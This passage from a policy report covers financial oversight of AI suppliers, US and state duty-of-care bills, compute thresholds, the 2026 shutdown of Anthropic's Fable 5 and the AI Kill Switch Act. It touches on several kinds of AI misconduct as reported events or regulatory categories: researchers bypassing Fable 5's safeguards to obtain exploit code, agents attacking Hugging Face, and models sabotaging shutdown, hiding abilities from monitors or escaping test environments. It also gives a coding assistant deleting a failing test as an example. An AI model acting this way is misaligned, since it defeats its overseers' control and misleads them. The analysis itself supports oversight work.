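That maximum is about 0.5 percent of the company's annual turnover. Under the AI Act, the same company could face a fine of up to 3 percent, or about €1.1 billion, for breaking the rules on high-risk systems.

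Under Article 35 of DORA, overseers can use the penalty only to make a supplier hand over information, submit to an inspection or report on what it has done about their recommendations. They cannot use it to punish an outage or to force the supplier to adopt a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't, and overseers can make a refusal public. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend their use of the supplier or end their contracts with it.

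This last power is strong but difficult to use. Regulators designate a company because banks would struggle to replace it, so ordering banks to stop using it could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. The power would work better if regulators made banks prepare a replacement in advance. In practice, most of the pressure on suppliers will probably come from daily penalties and bad publicity, neither of which compensates a bank's customers after a failure.

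### Britain's slow start

Parliament created a similar system in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but nothing visible happened for more than a year afterwards. Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) reports that the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that it was unclear "why HM Treasury has been so slow to use the new powers".

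The committee was especially worried about AI, which more than 75 percent of British financial firms were using, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*. Witnesses warned about dependence on foreign AI and cloud companies. The committee also found that regulators were not running AI-specific stress tests, which show how firms would cope with a shock (evidence summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). It wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

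The Treasury replied in April that it was still gathering evidence but expected to make its first decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In July it designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It added five suppliers of financial technology and data in November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). The Treasury has therefore met the committee's request on cloud providers but has not yet designated a specialist AI developer. The committee welcomed the first designations and said the government might need to add specific AI firms later, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

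| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | Three EU financial authorities | The Treasury, after consulting regulators |
| Who inspects them | A lead overseer and a joint team | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority |
| Number designated | 19 | 9 |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |
| Main duty | Manage technology risks well enough to keep services running | Follow six fundamental rules and more detailed ones on resilience |
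| Main sanctions | Daily penalties for not cooperating; limits on banks' use of the supplier | Public censure; limits on supplying financial firms |

The British rules come closer to a duty of care. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares the six fundamental rules to the broad principles that financial firms must follow. One of the six rules requires suppliers to act with due skill, care and diligence. Regulators could rely on that rule against a company that sent out an untested update, even if no specific rule mentioned updates. They can also commission a detailed review of a supplier, similar to those they already order at banks (Claims Journal, 2024).

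The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that oversight covers only the systemic services that a supplier sells to the financial sector. Banks also remain responsible for the risks that their suppliers create. This is sensible, since a bank that could blame everything on its supplier would have less reason to keep a backup. But a bank can't prepare without knowing how its supplier might fail, and only the regulators have the power to find that out.

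### How far do banks share the same AI?

The case for designating AI developers depends on how many banks use the same models, and for what. A Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey published in November 2024 found that outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17 percent two years earlier. The three most commonly named model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of all mentions of model suppliers, and the top three cloud suppliers accounted for 73 percent of cloud mentions. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, warned in the same month about dependence on a small number of AI suppliers.

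These figures support concern about concentration, but they do not show that a failure would stop payments. The survey counted how often firms named each supplier, not how much of their work would stop without it, so a bank that uses a model to summarise meetings would count the same as one that uses it to approve payments. The survey is also now two years old.

In November 2026, the European Central Bank published a paper on AI in credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. It found that institutions that use the same technology can face shared risks, even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If an update makes a model worse at reading financial statements, a bank may lend to the wrong companies while a fund manager buys the wrong shares.

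If a supplier's AI model makes the same mistake at 20 banks, the failure is harder to notice than an outage, because each bank may think its own results are only slightly odd. When a service stops, everyone knows within minutes and can start using a backup. DORA and the British rules concentrate on keeping services available and secure. To catch shared errors, regulators would need to compare results across banks or give several banks' models the same test cases.

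A second AI supplier is not always a reliable backup. The two models might run in the same cloud region, where one power failure would stop both. The second supplier may also lack the capacity to serve every bank that switches to it at once, even if it could take on any one of them. Suppose two suppliers each serve half the banks and normally use 80 percent of their computing power. If one fails and all its customers move to the other, demand there will reach 160 percent of capacity, and more than a third of requests will go unanswered.

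European regulators seem to be moving towards direct oversight of specialist AI companies. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, they signalled that DORA could eventually cover these companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) says officials thought this was likely. Neither outlet reports a date or a decision about a particular company. Designation would probably not require a new law, because DORA's criteria already cover any technology supplier that finance depends on heavily enough.

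### The outages of November 2026

Several failures shortly before the conference made the subject seem more urgent. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the U.S. National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

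The November outages are therefore poor evidence of common-cause failure, and they aren't evidence of how reliable AI models are. The Microsoft outage does show how many organisations depend on one supplier, as did a cloud failure in October 2025 that affected many financial firms. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites that failure as background to the British designations.

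AI may have played an indirect part in at least one case. The U.S. director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on work to patch software flaws. AI now finds such flaws much faster than people can, so organisations have to install more updates in less time, and each update could go wrong. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports that regulators also heard calls to act on poor patching by big technology companies. A rule that rewarded only speed could make another outage like CrowdStrike's more likely, because the faulty file in that case was itself a security update. Suppliers can release urgent patches in stages over a few hours, which takes longer but limits the damage from a bad one.

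### Could energy and health do the same?

Direct oversight could extend to companies that supply AI models to hospitals and power grids, but health and energy regulators would first need a register of who uses those models. Financial regulators already have registers that show which banks use a supplier and for what. A similar register for AI would have to include models that arrive inside another company's product, because a hospital may know the name of its scheduling software without knowing which developer's model runs inside it.

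They would also need inspectors. European and British financial authorities already employ many people who examine complicated companies. In the United States, CISA is the obvious agency to inspect suppliers across several sectors, but it lacks the staff and legal powers to do so, and sector designation alone would not provide them.

The sectors would do better to share one oversight team than to copy DORA separately. Suppose an AI developer serves a tenth of a country's banks, hospitals and power companies. Each sector's regulator might decide that the developer is too small to designate as critical, yet one bad update could disrupt all three sectors at once, as CrowdStrike's did. A joint team could add up the dependence across sectors and inspect the developer's servers once instead of three times. Each regulator would still have to decide what its operators need when a model fails, because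 a bank may be able to wait a few hours for a credit score, but a hospital can't wait that long to decide which patient to treat first.

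## A legal duty of care for developers of the most capable AI

A duty of care would protect anyone whom a careless AI developer might foreseeably hurt, including people who have never used AI. Bank regulators, by comparison, inspect technology suppliers to protect the financial system. American negligence law may already impose a duty of care on developers, but a court can spell out what it requires only after someone has been harmed. Since 2024, lawmakers have tried to define the duty in advance. California's legislature passed one version, but the governor vetoed it. California and New York then settled for laws that make large developers publish safety plans and follow them. In September 2026, a group of U.S. senators was negotiating a federal duty of care, but the talks stalled before anyone published a bill.

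### California's vetoed duty of reasonable care

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent the models from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm".

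That definition included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, whether the model carried out the attack or gave somebody precise instructions for it. It also covered weapons of mass destruction, equally damaging crimes by a model acting with little human supervision, and other harms of similar gravity.

Under the bill, courts judging reasonable care would consider the quality of the developer's written safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the plans of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Comparing rivals makes sense in an industry too young to have settled customs, but it works badly if they are all careless, which was the problem in the 1932 tugboat case.

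Developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit and the ability to shut a model down fully. Before shutting one down, they would have had to consider whether this would disrupt critical infrastructure. Few later proposals address this conflict as directly.

An earlier draft of California's SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. State Senator Scott Wiener changed this to "reasonable care" in August 2024, after criticism from AI companies. The change made the duty much easier to meet, because a developer can show that it was careful even when nobody can be sure that a model is safe.

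OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate these risks. Supporters of open models, which anyone can download and alter, feared that the original developer would be held responsible for what others did with modified copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards to large models even for basic functions, whether or not they were used in risky settings. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

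The objection about settings is reasonable for a model that runs a pump, but weak for one that can write attack software, because that ability is equally dangerous whoever the model's customers are. The warning about smaller models is harder to answer.

### What California and New York enacted

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Wiener had also written. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law closely.

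| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
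| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous and how it responds. The framework must also cover how the company uses outside evaluators, protects model weights from theft, and handles the risks of using a model internally before release. The developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send state officials a summary of its assessments of internal use. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

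SB 53 gives infrastructure less protection than SB 1047 would have. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident of certain kinds. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a model to help plan and carry out an attack on a water utility, the attack would therefore seem to fall outside the definition. So would an ordinary outage at the developer, even if it left hospitals without a service they relied on.

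The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to a duty of care. Hochul's amendments removed that prohibition and created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers.

### Is following your own safety plan a duty of care?

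Suppose two large developers each release a model without testing whether it can break into the control systems of a power station. One had promised in its published plan to run that test on every model, while the other had promised only to consider such tests where appropriate. Under SB 53, the first developer has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although they took the same risk. A court applying ordinary negligence law would treat the two alike, because it would ask whether a careful developer would have run the test.

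SB 53 therefore requires developers to follow the plans they publish, but mostly lets them decide what those plans say. That gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its plan vague. The law limits this somewhat by listing subjects that every plan must cover and by requiring publication, which lets customers, rivals and journalists see which plans lack detail.

A developer also owes this duty to the state, not to the people it might injure. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and victims receive none of the money. The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine would not persuade a company to pay for a $5 million safeguard, even if the company were certain to be caught. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $200 million on computing power could have owed $20 million for a first violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

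Victims may still benefit indirectly. A published plan is good evidence of which dangers a developer knew about and which precautions it considered reasonable. California's evidence code also lets courts presume negligence when somebody breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. A plaintiff could argue that this presumption applies to a developer that ignored its own plan, though the argument would not work against a developer that followed a bad plan.

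### The duty that senators discussed in September 2026

The Senate draft would have set a standard independent of a company's own plan. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators were Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The details came from unnamed sources, including Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks, and the terms were still changing.

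The government could have enforced the duty before an accident instead of relying on lawsuits afterward. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court.

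If a developer wanted to release a model unusually good at finding flaws in industrial control equipment, the commerce secretary might ask for proof that it had taken reasonable steps. The developer would send its test results and a description of its safeguards. If officials thought the safeguards were too easy to remove, they might block the release, and the developer might go to court. A judge would then have to decide how much to defer to the officials, whether to hear secret evidence about the flaws, and whether the model could go on sale while the case was pending. A year-long case might outlast the model's commercial life, so the interim ruling on sales would often decide the dispute in practice.

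No hospital or utility depends on a model that has not been released, so blocking its release does not interrupt their services. But a power to block releases would not cover a model that the developer uses only internally, which could still escape or attack someone else's network.

The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as their use in designing nuclear or biological weapons. The exact wording of this preemption could decide whether victims gained or lost from the bill. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let a man whose wife was killed by a boat propeller sue over the engine's lack of a propeller guard. The federal boating statute displaced any state "law or regulation", which the court held did not include ordinary negligence claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient could not sue over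 a burst heart catheter because the statute on medical devices displaced state "requirements", which did include such claims. If an AI law used the second kind of wording and let only the commerce secretary enforce the new duty, victims would lose the negligence claims they can already bring over those risks and could not sue under the new duty.

### Why the talks stalled

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been about to propose a bill in July when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a report by the Washington news outlet Punchbowl that Newsquawk relayed. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that Cruz cancelled a committee session scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

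Talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill picked up in September after reports that AI agents had hacked outside systems. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described difficulties ahead, though the bill was still the most likely route to action that year.

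Stan identifies the main dispute as who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful ones. Cruz later spoke of a role for "independent judges". Cruz and Cantwell also seem to have disagreed about scope. Cruz described the bill as dealing with biological or nuclear threats, while Cantwell also wanted to test whether models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks. Scope matters more to utilities and hospitals than almost anything else in the draft, because a bill confined to biological and nuclear weapons would do little to protect their networks.

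The senators also disagreed about whether a federal standard should preempt state laws. Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Cruz considered a single national standard essential.

Republican leaders outside the talks did not want any law. Roll Call reports that President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves. Time was also short, since the House planned to sit for only one week before the November elections and the Senate for three.

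Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the elections.

### Two demands for stricter rules

On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders to demand more than the negotiators were offering. Five individuals also signed the letter, which ARI (2026) published. One was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly. The signatories wanted the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards. They called for compulsory independent audits, and for models to be examined before companies use them internally as well as before release. They also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

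The demand for government standards was partly a criticism of the approach in SB 53. A House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would extend that approach nationwide. According to Roll Call, it would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. In the signatories' view, states would give up the chance to pass stronger laws in return for a duty the biggest developers already have in California.

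Cantwell published a framework for legislation on 7 October. Under the proposal, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the standards agency NIST would write measurable standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover AI-enabled cyberattacks, loss of human control, and agents that escape from secure test environments. No covered model could be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met them.

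Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) adds that developers would have to disclose risks and report safety incidents, and that the government would help states and cities protect critical infrastructure against AI-powered attacks. Earlier that year, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill under which NIST would write only voluntary testing standards, so the October framework was a considerable change. The framework did not include legislative text or settle the penalties.

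Cantwell's plan relies on detailed standards, while the Senate draft relied on a general duty. Standards make clear what a developer must do, and an auditor can check compliance. But they can arrive late, as they have in the EU, and they cover only the dangers their drafters thought of. A general duty applies to new dangers immediately but leaves developers unsure what it requires. The two would work best together, with NIST's standards as the minimum and the duty of care covering whatever the standards leave out.

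### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027, so Cantwell may return as chair of the Commerce Committee. On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen that the next majority leader needed a "day-one plan" for AI. He asked for policies that support outside evaluation, reduce cyber and biological risks and hold AI companies accountable, and he suggested a select committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

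The following day, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, want that debate held in public. They blame Schumer for doing much of the Senate's earlier work on AI in private meetings, and note that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The September draft was also too secretive, since voters could learn about its duty of care only through leaks.

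A new majority makes a bill more likely to reach a vote, but not necessarily to become law. Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. That would leave them four votes short of overcoming a filibuster and, if every senator voted, 11 short of overriding a veto by Trump, which also requires two thirds of the House. Any duty of care that passes before 2029 will therefore need substantial Republican support or a president who has changed his mind. The obvious thing for Democrats to offer in exchange is preemption. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

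### The case for a duty on developers

Kierans and colleagues argue that the risks begin during development, before any operator can take precautions. Thieves might steal a half-finished model, or the model might escape from the company testing it. A water utility can fit a pressure switch to protect itself against its own AI, but it can't supervise a laboratory on the other side of the country. This is a good argument against making safety mainly the job of those who use AI.

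Kierans and colleagues also argue that part of the duty already exists. NIST's risk management framework for AI is voluntary, but American courts may look to such standards when they decide what was reasonable. In a companion document on generative AI, NIST suggests that companies make a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a company without such a plan breaches its duty of care and would be liable for any damage that followed.

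That conclusion is too strong. The halting plan is one suggestion in a long list, and NIST lets companies use the framework as best suits their needs. A jury could treat the lack of a plan as evidence of carelessness, but wouldn't have to. Victims would also have to prove that a plan would have prevented their injuries, and Kierans and colleagues describe how hard it is to establish causes. For example, when a hospital doctor reviews an AI system's advice and makes the final decision, courts can struggle to tell whether the doctor or the system was at fault.

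Kierans and colleagues' third argument is that careful records help the companies that keep them. Aviation software must meet the DO-178C standard, which requires developers to document their work so that others can trace each decision. They believe this has helped innovation by making liability more predictable. Ramakrishnan, by contrast, fears that the risk of creating evidence for plaintiffs will discourage research. Both can be right, since companies have reason to record results when they expect good ones and to avoid looking when they expect bad ones. A law that requires every developer to investigate and keep records removes that choice.

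However, companies can treat paperwork as a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found formal compliance alongside "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts. A duty of care has an advantage over a checklist here, because a company can complete every form and still be careless.

### The case against

Critics object that nobody knows what reasonable care means for frontier AI. A developer told to design "with the goal" of preventing catastrophes might satisfy the duty with a sincere effort, or might have to delay a release for a year of further tests. It would learn which was required only after spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Drivers and factory owners face equally vague duties, but courts have decided thousands of cases about them. The Learned Hand test helps little with rare AI catastrophes because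 nobody knows the probability of the harm.

The lack of settled practice makes this worse. A court can judge a surgeon by asking other surgeons what they would have done, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their methods change within months. The experts who know those methods best usually work for the defendant or its competitors. Kierans and colleagues admit that NIST's documents contain no clear template for governing frontier development. A legislature could reduce the problem by listing a few precautions that reasonable care always requires, such as testing for dangerous abilities, securing the weights and having a plan to halt. Developers would then know the minimum, and courts could develop the rest case by case.

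A duty of care may also favour large companies. If lawyers, tests and records cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, but 4 percent for one with $500 million. Large developers also have more influence over the wording of the law. If Punchbowl's report was right, one company's disagreements were enough to hold up the Senate bill in July.

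SB 53 limits the cost by reserving its fullest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish reports on their models and report serious incidents. It is fair to spare them some paperwork, but revenue is a poor basis for setting safety duties because a small company's model can cause as much damage as a large company's. It would make more sense to require reasonable care of every frontier developer and exempt the smaller ones only from some of the paperwork.

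### When a compute threshold misses leading models

California and New York have to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate, and both use the amount of computation in training. Engineers estimate this with a simple rule. They multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on), and then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens:

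6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 operations

That is just under SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Training on one trillion more tokens, about 3 percent more, would take the total to 1.02 × 10^26 and bring the model under the law. Later fine-tuning by the same developer also counts, so a model can cross the threshold after its main training has finished.

The compute threshold could miss some of the most capable models. A large developer that has already trained one model above the threshold could then use better methods to build a more capable one with only 6 × 10^25 operations, which would fall below it.

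The developer would still be covered by SB 53, because a company with enough revenue counts as a large frontier developer once it has trained one model above the threshold. But the law requires public reports only for new *frontier* models, so the developer would have no duty to publish one on the new model, even if it were among the most capable in the world. A careless developer might not publish one voluntarily. A new company that never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under the act, however capable its models became.

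Steady improvement in training methods would make such cases more common. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A level that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. Newsom's warning about smaller models assumed that the dangerous ones would be specialised. If training methods improve quickly enough, general-purpose models at the frontier could fall below the threshold too.

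Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but they would soon have to lower it again, and each cut would cover more old and harmless models. Regulators would also depend on developers to report their own totals, since outsiders can only estimate them. The EU has a partial solution, which Kierans and colleagues describe. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, using evidence such as benchmark results, autonomy and the number of business users. Kierans and colleagues complain that it is unclear when the Commission would do so.

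A threshold based on a company's spending would be less likely to become outdated than one based on the computing used to train a model. A developer that spent more than a certain amount on AI research and computing would owe a duty of care for all its models. Tests for dangerous abilities could then be used to identify which models needed extra precautions, and to extend the duty to a small company with an unusually capable model. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, which gives the legislature an early opportunity to make this change.

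As Rozen described it, the Senate draft applied to models "with the most advanced capabilities" rather than setting a fixed numerical threshold. A developer would not know whether it owed the duty until someone had measured its model's capabilities, and the senators had not agreed on who should run the tests.

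## Government power to order an AI system shut down

The Senate draft would have let the government block a model before its release. Ordering a developer to switch off a model already in use is more drastic. The U.S. government did this in June 2026, when it used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline. Legislators in Washington and London have proposed powers designed for such shutdowns, but their proposals do little for the organisations that would lose the service.

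### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

The Commerce Department's order arrived three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access to Fable 5 by any foreign national in any country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

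Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, but 9to5Mac, quoting Axios, reports that Anthropic would have needed a licence even to transfer the models within the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of these controls on a particular frontier model.

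The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order did very little to reduce the hacking help available from AI models.

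Anthropic also objected to the process, because the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided the law set out a fair and transparent procedure.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

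By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to some future models. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) noted that nobody outside knew what the company had changed to address access by foreigners, supposedly the point of the order. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved customers at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). No published procedure governed that request either.

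Anthropic's older models stayed online, so most users lost a better tool but still had a service. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies with Fable 5 built into their own software might face interruptions, especially if their systems automatically adopted the newest model. Switching to an older model could also require new checks against contracts and industry rules. Anthropic did not offer refunds or compensation in either of its announcements.

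The order also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and repair security flaws, so it may have made some infrastructure less safe for a while.

This was a mild test of a shutdown's effects because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short a time for anyone to reorganise an emergency department around it. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for a year could have done much more harm.

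### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, order an AI system shut down.

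The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices for cloud computing. It places duties on a company that runs such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. That could include a large software company that builds its product on another developer's model.

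Once a company qualifies, its duties seem to extend to all its systems above the $100 million threshold, including those it uses only internally. But a new company with one very capable model would have no duties until the year after its sales reached $500 million. CISA could close that gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year afterwards.

CISA would also have 90 days to write rules requiring each company to be able to:

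1. stop inference, which means running the model to produce answers;
2. end users' access;
3. suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the government considers risky;
4. shut the system down.

Before writing the rules, CISA must consider requiring a graduated response. The developer might first slow the model down or limit its computing power, then disable one of its abilities, and suspend or shut down the whole system only if the danger was serious enough. The developer might also move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The bill also requires CISA to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, which California's vetoed SB 1047 acknowledged too.

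Under the bill, CISA could consider the graduated response and decide against it, although Lieu's office says the bill would establish it. An emergency order could still require a developer to slow a model down, but the developer might never have built a way to do so. Ninety days is also very little time for CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff.

### Which incidents would justify an order

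The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and could issue an order only after a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
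- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from the software that monitors it or can shut it down;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Unintended behaviour is the only type of incident that must cause harm before it counts, so officials could sometimes order a shutdown before any harm occurs. Loss of control is defined so broadly that it might include a programming assistant deleting a failing test to make its work look finished, which would not justify shutting down a national service. The main protection against overreaction is a requirement that the order be proportionate to the incident.

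The list covers misuse much less well. When a criminal tricks a model into helping with a cyberattack, the goal is the criminal's, and the model may hide nothing and obey every instruction to stop. The Amazon researchers' discovery would probably not have qualified as an incident, so the Commerce Department would still have needed its export law. Lieu's office nevertheless presents the bill as an answer to the Fable 5 case and to future models with inadequate safeguards.

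The bill also excludes behaviour during "structured testing". Lawyers could argue over whether that exception covers an attack that starts in a test and spreads outside it, as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face did.

Developers would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That is too slow for an emergency power, since the secretary can't order a response to an incident that nobody has reported. The New York and California laws set much shorter deadlines for the most urgent incidents.

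### Appeals, records and fines

After a shutdown order, the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did) and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or an examination of the records. Preserving the weights lets investigators study what went wrong and the service resume if the order turns out to be a mistake.

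A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If CISA did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The developer would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

Under this procedure, Anthropic would have received an answer or a silent refusal within a week. But the bill would not have resolved the company's main complaint, because it requires the government to explain the order to Congress, not to the company. The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no procedure for lifting one.

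A developer that disobeyed an order could owe up to $20 million a day. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, which works out as:

$17 billion ÷ 92 days = about $185 million a day

The maximum fine is about 11 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue. If a model brought in more than that share, Anthropic could make more money by leaving it on and paying the fine. But the attorney general could also ask a federal court to enforce the order, and few companies would openly defy a judge.

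Other violations, such as having no shutdown capability, carry fines of up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year.

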